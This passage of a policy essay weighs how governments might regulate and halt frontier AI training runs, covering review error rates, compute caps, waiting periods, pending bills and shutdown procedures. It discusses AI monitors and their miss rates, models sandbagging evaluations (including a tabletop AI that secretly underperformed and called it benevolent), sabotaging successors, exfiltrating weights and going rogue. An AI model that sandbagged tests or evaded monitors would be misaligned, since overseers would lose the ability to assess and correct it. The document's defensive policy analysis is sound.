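The representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so drawing attention to MCAS could be expensive.

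A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

The FAA had legal power, a large budget and decades of experience, but its engineers did not know about a change that Boeing made after they had looked at the original design. An AI agency could have the same advantages and still fail in the same way. AI developers change their methods during a run much more often than Boeing changed its aircraft, so an agency that approved a plan in January might know little about what the company was doing by March. The FAA also had about five years to certify the MAX, while a frontier run may take a few months.

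Delegation worked tolerably well for a long time, and American air travel became extremely safe under it. But aviation rules can be corrected after accidents, as they were in December 2020, when Congress tightened them after two crashes that killed 346 people. If a training run is existentially dangerous, a regulator that approves it may not get the chance to tighten the rules afterwards.

### Publishing the research

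Plan A depends less on official reviewers because it would let almost anyone inspect the research. 80,000 Hours describes the plan's principle of "total research transparency", under which companies would publish what happens in their frontier research data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations with chatbots would stay private.

Kokotajlo argues that openness would greatly improve safety research, help outsiders notice unsafe practices and prevent abuses of power. It would also reduce reliance on visiting auditors, who see what the company chooses to show them and may not know which questions would expose a problem. Engineers at rival laboratories do the same work every day. They could read the published records continuously, and their employers would gain if a competitor had to stop. Academics and foreign governments could read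 the records too.

Openness also makes the agency's work easier. Finding a hidden danger in a training plan takes rare skill, but judging a specific objection from a competent rival takes somewhat less, so an agency with 30 good reviewers might manage under Plan A even though it couldn't alone. Openness would also help with dangers that an ordinary safety review could miss. Kokotajlo wants people to know exactly what values a company is training into its AIs, and compares this to the ingredient label on food. An AI's secret loyalty to the company's chief executive would be much harder to hide from thousands of readers than from a handful of auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

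Publication also spreads dangerous methods. If the leading companies published a technique that gave the same capability for a third of the compute, a hidden site with 5,000 chips could match a 58-day run in 19 days without doing any of the research. Kokotajlo wants others to catch up because he fears one company or country getting far ahead. He relies on governments to monitor the chips, but that might not stop someone from using a published method to train a small model that could help make a biological weapon.

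Governments could make exceptions to publication and keep some methods secret, such as those for training models on virus data. But companies could use any exception to hide other things, and whoever decides which exceptions are justified would need the same expertise and independence as the reviewers whose work publication was supposed to reduce.

Rivals may not be reliable critics either. If every leading laboratory uses the same risky method, none has much reason to complain about it. A company might also raise weak objections to delay a competitor, and the agency would have to sort these from the serious ones while the competitor's chips sat idle. Academics have fewer commercial motives, but most lack the compute to repeat a frontier experiment.

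An objection has no effect until somebody with authority acts on it. The AI Futures Project's own account of how Plan A might fail includes regulators who remain too deferential to the companies and decision-makers who approve safety cases because they want the work to succeed. In those scenarios, the monitoring works and the evidence is available. The FAA was in a similar position in December 2018, when its analysts had told it to expect more crashes.

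## Choosing a rule when the agency may be wrong

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA risked either grounding a safe fleet or leaving a dangerous one in the air. An agency that licenses training runs could likewise stop a safe run or allow a dangerous one. Unless it gets better at telling safe runs from dangerous ones, it can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

### How the errors add up

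As an illustration, suppose companies propose 20 frontier runs a year and 2 per cent of them are dangerous. The agency catches 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly stops 20 per cent of the safe ones.

In an average year it stops about four safe runs. It misses a tenth of the dangerous ones, so 0.2 per cent of all runs are dangerous and go ahead anyway. Over ten years, or 200 runs, the chance that it misses at least one is:

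1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

If the agency catches only half of the dangerous runs, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the agency would have to catch 99.75 per cent of them.

These results depend heavily on the assumed share of dangerous runs. The table's middle three columns give the chance that at least one dangerous run goes ahead within ten years. The last column assumes that the agency catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and stops 20 per cent of safe ones.

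| Share of runs that are dangerous | No agency | Agency catches half | Agency catches 90% | Stopped runs that are truly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 220 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 39% | 10% | 1 in 45 |
| 2% | 98% | 87% | 33% | 1 in 12 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 87% | 1 in 3 |

Nobody knows what share of training runs are dangerous, and the share probably rises as models become more capable. People who agree about how skilled the agency is could still disagree about whether to have one, because they estimate this share differently. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent will expect the agency to stop more than 200 safe runs for every dangerous one it catches, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent will think that even a very good agency only delays disaster.

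Even at 2 per cent, 11 of every 12 runs the agency stops are safe. Companies could truthfully complain that most of its refusals are wrong, and politicians might respond by making the agency more lenient.

The formula also assumes that the agency's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because developers copy one another's methods. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the agency's tests cannot detect the danger at any point in the decade, and that otherwise they catch every dangerous run. The average catch rate is still 90 per cent, but the chance of missing at least one run falls from 33 to about 10 per cent. If the tests cannot detect the danger, though, the agency lets about four dangerous runs through. Not every missed run would end in catastrophe. If one in five did, the 33 per cent chance of a miss with independent mistakes would mean about an 8 per cent chance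 of catastrophe.

### How much risk is worth taking

In principle, the agency should stop a run when the expected loss from allowing it is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of stopping a safe run, it should stop the run when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose that wrongly stopping a run costs $5 billion and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, with each life valued at a modest $1 million. The agency should then stop any run with more than about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of catastrophe. No existing test could show that a frontier run is that safe.

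This calculation overstates the case for stopping runs because it assumes that the danger disappears when the agency stops one. Another company or country may carry out a similar run a few months later, and delaying useful AI could also lead to deaths. But even if stopping the run removed only a hundredth of the danger, the break-even point would still be about 1 in 16,000.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives an example with a far higher limit, an average of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. It compares this with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. At 1 per cent each per month, three companies would reach a combined risk of about 42 per cent in a year and a half.

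The authors call their threshold "enormously high", and few people would call it safe. They based it on what they think the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. In their example, going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces that to around 40 per cent.

### Who has to prove what

Many reviews of frontier runs would probably end without a clear answer, so the law has to set a default for those cases. The run goes ahead if the regulator must prove danger, and stops if the developer must prove safety.

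This choice could matter more than the quality of the staff. With the same 20 runs a year and 2 per cent share, suppose that reviewers are confidently right in 40 per cent of cases, confidently wrong in 5 per cent and unable to tell in the other 55 per cent.

| Who must prove the case | Safe runs stopped each year | Dangerous runs caught | Chance of missing at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
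| Regulator must prove danger | 1 | 40% | 91% |
| Developer must prove safety | 12 | 95% | 18% |

The reviewers and the evidence are the same in both rows. Putting the burden of proof on developers greatly reduces the danger, but it also stops well over half of the safe runs.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations prepared for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, argues that the burden of proof should fall on developers, as it does in other high-risk industries. Under the companies' voluntary policies, a developer keeps going until tests show that a model already has a dangerous ability. Miotti objects that this would work only with a complete list of dangerous abilities and scenarios and a reliable test for each, and that nobody has either.

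The burden of proof also changes what companies want to know. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer benefits from delay and can benefit from not looking for the danger. Requiring the developer to prove safety means that uncertainty costs it money, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests but also a stronger reason to make weak evidence look convincing.

This rule protects well when reviewers know they are unsure but much less well when they have been fooled, so the agency would still need enough skill to reject a bad safety case. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve one. If reviewers wrongly accepted the developer's argument for 20 per cent of dangerous runs instead of 5 per cent, the chance of missing a dangerous run over ten years would rise from 18 to 55 per cent.

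If no developer can yet prove that its most advanced systems are safe, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban. Miotti more or less accepts this, arguing that adequate safeguards do not exist. A legislature that wants a ban would do better to pass one openly, because an agency that must refuse every application will come under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

### Limiting research by its share of compute

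An agency that cannot judge the risk of individual training runs can still count chips and check dates. The AI Futures Project would start with the rules that need the least expertise and move towards judging risk as the government's skills improve.

The simplest rule is a pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only for outside customers and leave any surplus idle. The authors think the United States could order some form of pacing with essentially no preparation. But companies could generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

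Kokotajlo suggests a milder rule, with 80 per cent of compute going to customers and 20 per cent to research and training. He told 80,000 Hours that companies now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He expects the change to lower prices for customers a little, because more chips would be serving them. He also thinks China would catch up only a little, since much of its progress comes from copying American work.

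To enforce the 80/20 rule, the government has to know how many chips each company has and roughly what the chips are being used for. It doesn't need to understand any particular experiment. But the rule slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and it lets a company do anything it likes with its 20 per cent. A company with a million chips would have 200,000 left for research, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

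The effect also wears off as companies buy more chips. Cutting research from 50 to 20 per cent of a company's compute reduces its research compute by a factor of 2.5. If the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute is back where it started after about 16 months.

The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter division, with at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. A regulator would normally have trouble telling safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the proposal requires companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

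This is a clever way to make up for an agency's lack of expertise, but the publication rule could make the research less useful. Safety researchers might avoid experiments on the newest models because publishing the code would reveal trade secrets. Under the proposal, the safety share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that companies could misuse all of it without doing much harm, and would rise if the results were good.

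Companies could also get research done through their customers. An outside firm might use the model to generate training data and then sell it back to the developer. The authors would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use. They think interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rules if the penalties were harsh, but they would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies as well.

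Their main reservation is that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The authors most want a slowdown late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety research.

### Making new models wait

Another rule would require companies to use only older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of nine months after a model finishes training. A company could sell its new model to the public immediately but would have to wait before using it to help build the next one.

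Auditors would need to know when each model finished training and whether a given job counted as AI research, but they would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The delay would give people outside the company time to find faults, and it would postpone when a model could sabotage its successor's training or give the successor its own goals. It would also hold up safety research unless the rule made an exception, and companies might abuse any exception.

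The faster AI would otherwise improve itself, the more this rule slows research. If new models speed up research only slightly, using one from nine months ago is a minor inconvenience. The authors hope this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which combines a limit on research compute with a waiting period for new models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that both would take effect on 1 April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the compute limit or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might optimistically gain a year or so.

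The limit would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The waiting period would start when the developer last changed the model's parameters. Until the period ended, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, but could train and test it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

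From July 2027, the bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Officials would need much more expertise to use these powers than to apply the fixed limits, because they would have to decide what pace is too fast.

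Lifland and colleagues worry most about the bill's exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. A company could do its research with a new, efficient model under this threshold instead of waiting to use a larger one. The waiting period therefore achieves less when algorithms improve faster. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches a nine-month-old model trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the new model matches a nine-month-old model trained with about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

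Developers would have to publish regular reports on how they divide their compute, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect. Until then, the state would have no power to audit the developers. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Startups could do AI research with a large developer's newest models, and their results might reach that developer.

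Mowshowitz endorses the bill. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed one like it because he would have worried too much that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI may soon begin improving itself. Some OpenAI employees have also welcomed the bill, but one well-known staff member, who posts as Roon, has doubts about limits on the share of compute.

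Congress could prevent such experiments. A bipartisan federal draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it.

### Fixed ceilings on capability and size

A capability ceiling would forbid any model that scored above a fixed level. It would address the danger more directly than a compute limit does, because a company could not get around it with better algorithms. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, including some private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

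The government would need trustworthy scores for unreleased models, which are hard to get when models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform. Auditors could check for this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. A single score would still combine useful and dangerous skills, so a ceiling on it might block an excellent medical model and allow one that was mediocre overall but very good at designing viruses. A developer also wouldn't know that a model exceeded the ceiling until after training it.

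A ban on training runs above a certain size requires the least of officials, who need to find the chips and estimate the total FLOP but never have to test a model. Miotti recommends a worldwide limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with an exception for a single international project. Companies could train models below that limit, but they would need to show that any work above a second, lower threshold was safe.

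DeepSeek-R1 took roughly three to four times the compute this limit allows, so the ban would have stopped it whatever its risks. The limit would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved, so it would gradually restrict smaller companies and universities too.

| Rule | What the state must know | What the rule wastes or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Each company's chips and their broad uses | Slows safe research and allows any run that fits within the cap |
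| Waiting period for new models | When training ended and which jobs are AI research | Holds back useful research tools and may miss small, efficient models |
| Capability ceiling | Reliable scores for unreleased models | Blocks useful skills and may miss a narrow, dangerous one |
| Ban above a size | The location of chips and the total FLOP | Blocks all large runs and may miss dangerous small ones |

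The state could combine these rules. A waiting period covers some of what a compute cap misses, since a company with a model strong enough to do the research may be able to speed it up greatly within its 20 per cent.

Rules based on counting are also harder for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that an official could bias a risk assessment against a disliked company and nobody could prove it, while a compute limit applies equally to every large developer. But it still thinks a well-run system of risk assessment would be better because, unlike a fixed share of compute, it could reward a company for using a safer method or make a company withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving.

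### What happens in the tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project has explored these decisions in about 100 war games about a developing AI crisis. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China often agree to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres, though in a minority of games and usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue.

The games show how waiting for proof of danger can go wrong, since the proof may be the catastrophe itself. They also suggest that in a crisis, governments might accept measures that seem impossible beforehand. But they provide little evidence of how likely either outcome is, because the designers decide how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is, and the players don't risk a real economy when they switch off the chips.

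Players also describe the opposite error. In one story, the person playing an American AI had secretly decided that it was on humanity's side. Whenever governments tried to find out what the AI could do, it deliberately underperformed. The other players took this as a sign of hostility, though the AI's player later explained that it had been trying to make the transition go smoothly. A real agency would also have reason to be alarmed by such behaviour, and could stop a system that meant no harm.

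Exercises with serving officials may be better evidence of how governments would act. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. But an official who has an afternoon to respond to an imaginary emergency faces less pressure from companies and voters than a real minister would.

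### The case for resilience

A government could instead worry less about which training runs to allow and put most of its effort into making society more resilient. The argument is that AI's effects depend largely on how fast people and organisations change, so even rapid progress in the laboratories would leave time to adapt.

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm from any source. A government might pay for faster software repairs, better detection of new diseases, or backup systems for hospitals and power grids. These measures help against dangerous models that an agency approved by mistake, models trained abroad, and human attackers who use no AI. They don't require anyone to predict what a training run will produce, and they don't stop safe runs.

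Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If progress in AI research depends on open-ended tasks, people could remain a bottleneck for a long time, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

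People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that slow institutions are the problem. Kokotajlo agrees that society changes at the speed of human thought, but he expects AIs to think perhaps 100 times faster. Most AI research also happens inside a few companies, which can adopt a new model long before hospitals or government departments do. Lifland and colleagues report that in December 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was May 2027, and his colleagues' medians were later in 2027. On that schedule, few of the reforms would be finished in time.

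They also doubt that resilience would work against a system that was trying to defeat it. Stronger hospitals might limit the damage from a pathogen, but they would do little to help people regain control from an AI.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI can speed up its own development faster than people can respond. A government that is unsure can still repair software and prepare for pandemics, which are worthwhile either way. The waiting period is a reasonable first limit on development because it does little harm if new models speed up research only slightly. A ban on large runs is much harder to justify without a strong belief in the danger.

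### Signs that the agency cannot tell

An agency will rarely admit that it cannot do its job, and a catastrophe would reveal the failure too late. Lawmakers could decide in advance what evidence would make them change the rule.

The most direct test is to give the agency's reviewers cases in which another team has hidden a known danger and count how many they catch. If their true catch rate were below 90 per cent, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching the dangers in all of 29 independent cases. Showing the 99.75 per cent catch rate in the earlier example with the same confidence would take nearly 1,200 cases without a miss. A perfect score would be only modestly reassuring, since planted dangers may be easier to find than accidental ones. A much lower score would be a reason to stop relying on the agency's approvals.

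The agency could also check reviewers' judgement by asking them, before each run, for a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the finished model's score. If four of ten models then scored outside their ranges, the reviewers would almost certainly be overconfident, since well-judged ranges would miss four or more times in ten only about 1 per cent of the time. Large disagreements between assessors are also a bad sign. If one qualified assessor puts a run's risk at 0.01 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, averaging their answers does not tell the agency which of them understands the run.

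An agency that never refuses a run also deserves suspicion. In the original example, the agency would stop about 21 per cent of the runs it reviewed, so it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving all 20 in a year. A year without refusals could mean that developers had withdrawn their riskiest plans beforehand or that the agency was approving whatever they sent, and its records should show which.

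Other signs are easier for outsiders to see. Reporters or a victim may discover a serious incident before the agency does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A company may change its training method after approval without the reviewers noticing. The agency may regularly make its decisions after the run has finished, or base them entirely on tests that the developer designed and carried out.

One such failure might justify only a correction, but several together would be a good reason to stop judging runs individually and switch to a compute cap, a waiting period or a pause. The replacement rules need checking too. If models keep improving at the old rate under a compute cap, the cap is too loose or companies are evading it. If the agency caught planted dangers and made accurate forecasts for a year or two while the simpler rule remained in force, it could regain the power to approve individual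 runs.

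## Stopping training runs in an emergency

If a developer or an official comes to fear a training run that is already under way, someone needs the authority to stop it, and engineers need a procedure that works. Tightening the rules for future runs would not affect it. At the end of 2026, no major government had a law designed for stopping a run in progress, and companies were still building their procedures.

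### Who could order a stop today

Congress has never passed a law for halting a dangerous training run. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Export law restricts what companies may supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals. That can be enough to make a company withdraw a product it sells worldwide, but it is poorly suited to a model that stays inside an American laboratory. The president also has emergency economic powers, but they require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a company could reasonably argue that its research in Texas doesn't meet that requirement.

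The European Commission has clearer powers over a model on sale. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to reduce the model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not order anyone to stop training.

British ministers could try using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations when serious damage to human welfare or national security is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them. They might well cover a data centre in Britain, but few of the largest training runs take place there.

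In China, rules from 2023 allow regulators to suspend generative AI services offered to the public, but they do not cover models that a company develops without offering them publicly. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run anyway, since the state owns the main electricity grids and the Communist Party has great influence over the companies.

### The American proposals

Members of Congress and California legislators have proposed several ways to fill the gap. The table shows the status of the main proposals in the second week of December 2026.

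| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders almost as soon as it becomes law, most other measures after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release until the regulator approves | Announced on 3 December |
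| FRONTIER Act, revised | A model the government considers dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Relies on reviews by outside verifiers | Revised, without its original Republican co-leader |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department | Periodic outside evaluations, with power to block release | Leaked in October |
| California AB 1 | Risks the state considers too high | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency order | Introduced on 7 December |
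| California SB 11 | Work covered by a moratorium | The legislature, in advance | From the day the law takes effect | Introduced on 7 December |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal bills. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The sponsors promise due process and civil penalties as well as emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

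The 18-month delay could make those emergency powers hard to use well. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the Commerce Secretary could soon order a halt, but most of the other measures would not start until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary might have to act without the evaluators and standards meant to show when a halt is justified.

The MONITOR Act, announced by Senator Adam Schiff (news release, Targeted News Service), would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The model would stay unreleased until officials approved it, and nobody would have to prove an emergency. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers could still train models without a licence, so a research prototype that stays in the laboratory might never need one.

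The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, shows how hard it is to write a trigger. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or unauthorised access to a model's parameters, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and, only outside a designed evaluation, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack began during a hacking test, so a developer might argue that the deception category did not apply, although "loss of control" probably would.

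The July bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defined protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A regulator with months to decide could reasonably apply that test. In an emergency, officials would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk within hours, and the developer would know much more about the benefits than they would.

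Anthropic's draft bill has the most concrete threshold. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a listed cause, such as a biological weapon. An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company periodically, and the company could pay the evaluator if this did not affect the evaluator's independence.

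The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill are close to those in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly. SB 53 uses them to decide what companies must disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. It could do so by giving companies a statutory threshold to cite in court, whereas the administration now acts on looser authority. Anthropic says the draft contains policies it has advocated since June.

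Two other federal proposals appeared earlier in the year. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. The three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

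California's AB 1 is the clearest about training. It would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's "training, use or release", Newsweek reports, and state evaluators inside the company could keep the office informed. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the senators' package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans. Under a moratorium, officials would not have to recognise an emergency, but they would still have to decide which research counts as self-improvement.

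The state administration published recommendations on AI safety in November. They have no legal force, but Mowshowitz says AB 1 and SB 27, the bill to limit research compute, carry them out and in places go further. Governor Gavin Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new AI rules, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down.

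Unless a bill provides a different route, a company could challenge a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask a judge to suspend it while the case is pending. A company could ask a state court to set aside a California order. If a judge suspended an order for two weeks, a month-long run could get almost halfway to completion. A good law would therefore keep the stop in force during the challenge and require the court to decide quickly.

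### The alert and the first 30 minutes

A company will normally notice trouble before any government does. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its response procedure after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

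This makes a pause the default under uncertainty, which is right for an emergency. Pausing is also fairly cheap. At $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $300,000 an hour, or about $7 million a day. A day's pause therefore costs roughly one seven-hundredth of the $5 billion assumed earlier for wrongly cancelling a run, which means that much weaker evidence can justify a pause than a cancellation.

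Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what the AI is doing. In that time, 100,000 chips perform about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the model will hardly change. But agents can do a lot in half an hour. During the July attack, they exchanged an average of over 200 messages and files every half hour. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry a complete copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 out of the building in 18 minutes.

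But the procedure must also cope with false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent tasks a day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. The responders would receive 100 false alarms a day, about one every 14 minutes, and would often have two or more open at once. People in that position tend to start dismissing alerts. The company could pause only the agent that set off the alarm and save larger stops for alerts that a second monitor confirms, but if that agent was working with others, they might carry on without it.

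The monitor may also miss the danger completely. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only 8 every time. If it caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, a single check would have caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks on average. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

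A government official may hear of the problem much later. SB 53's usual 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is too long for an emergency. An emergency power would be much more useful if the company's most serious alerts also went directly to the regulator, or to an evaluator in the building who could call the person authorised to order a stop.

### Stopping one cluster

To stop a run, an operator first ends the job by telling the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, to release all the chips the run is using. The chips stop calculating almost immediately. The developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint and can resume from there if the alarm turns out to be false.

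Reinforcement learning runs are harder to stop because they may include thousands of agents working on separate machines. Ending the training program may not end a process that an agent has started elsewhere, so the operator also has to cancel the passwords and digital keys that the agents use. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and that blocks the credentials the agents need. It would be less useful against an agent that had stolen credentials the operator didn't know about.

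The staff should copy the logs and the contents of the machines' memory before repairing anything, because a repair can erase evidence, as OpenAI's did in early July.

The next step is to isolate the cluster from the internet and from the company's other computers. Staff should do this by hand, unplugging cables or switching off the outer routers, because an AI that has broken into the company's systems might falsify what the control screens show. If there is any sign that the model is trying to get out, isolation should come before the half-hour investigation. A permanent cap on outgoing traffic, like the one proposed for restricting chips to inference, would stretch those 18 minutes to about two weeks.

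The staff then have to secure the model's weights (its parameters). A developer may hold copies in checkpoint storage, in backups and at other sites, and each copy has to be guarded or locked. The company can make all encrypted copies unreadable at once by withdrawing the keys. Someone trustworthy should keep one set of keys offline, since investigators will need the model to work out what happened. Securing the weights is much easier if the company already has an accurate list of its copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technology for securing weights as only moderately ready, meaning it still needs significant work before companies can rely on it.

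Staff can then power down the chips. Operators have to cut the grid supply and also disable the backup batteries and generators, preferably while leaving the cooling on until the equipment is safe. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed a more ambitious design, in which each chip would need a renewable operating licence and would stop working without a valid one. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controls built into chips as low.

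Outsiders can confirm the last step fairly easily. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws about 100 to 200 megawatts when busy, so the electricity company would see most of that load disappear. Inspectors could then check the chips and the disconnected cables. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. But these checks would confirm only that the chips at that site are off, and the model's weights could already be running elsewhere.

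### Stopping every large data centre in a country

A government might want a national stop if it knew that some run was dangerous but not which one, or if a rogue model had spread between companies. It would need a current list of data centres, a person to call at each, and a standard order that every operator had rehearsed. Most of the steps above would then happen at many sites at once.

Switching off all of a country's AI chips in the same minute could damage the electricity system. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power at almost the same time, and grid operators had to control the rise in voltage. If a country had 10 million AI chips drawing 1.5 kilowatts each, switching them all off would remove 15,000 megawatts of demand, ten times as much. Data centre operators could end all the jobs immediately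 and then reduce the power in stages agreed with grid operators.

The government would also have to decide how much inference to allow. If the danger comes from an unfinished model, it can stop training and internal research but let customers keep using older models. If the danger comes from a model already in service, companies can return to the previous version. Barnett and colleagues similarly distinguish between restricting training, inference and later changes to a model, and point out that limits on training achieve little once somebody has trained a dangerous system. Stopping all inference makes sense only if officials cannot tell which models are affected, or if a rogue model controls the data centres.

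A complete stop would interrupt chatbots, and it would also force software companies, customer service lines, translators and doctors who use AI to write up notes to work without it. Some AI data centres also host ordinary websites, payment systems and medical records, so operators would need to know which machines they could turn off. Cyber defenders could lose a tool when they needed it, as Hugging Face would have in July under a total ban on inference.

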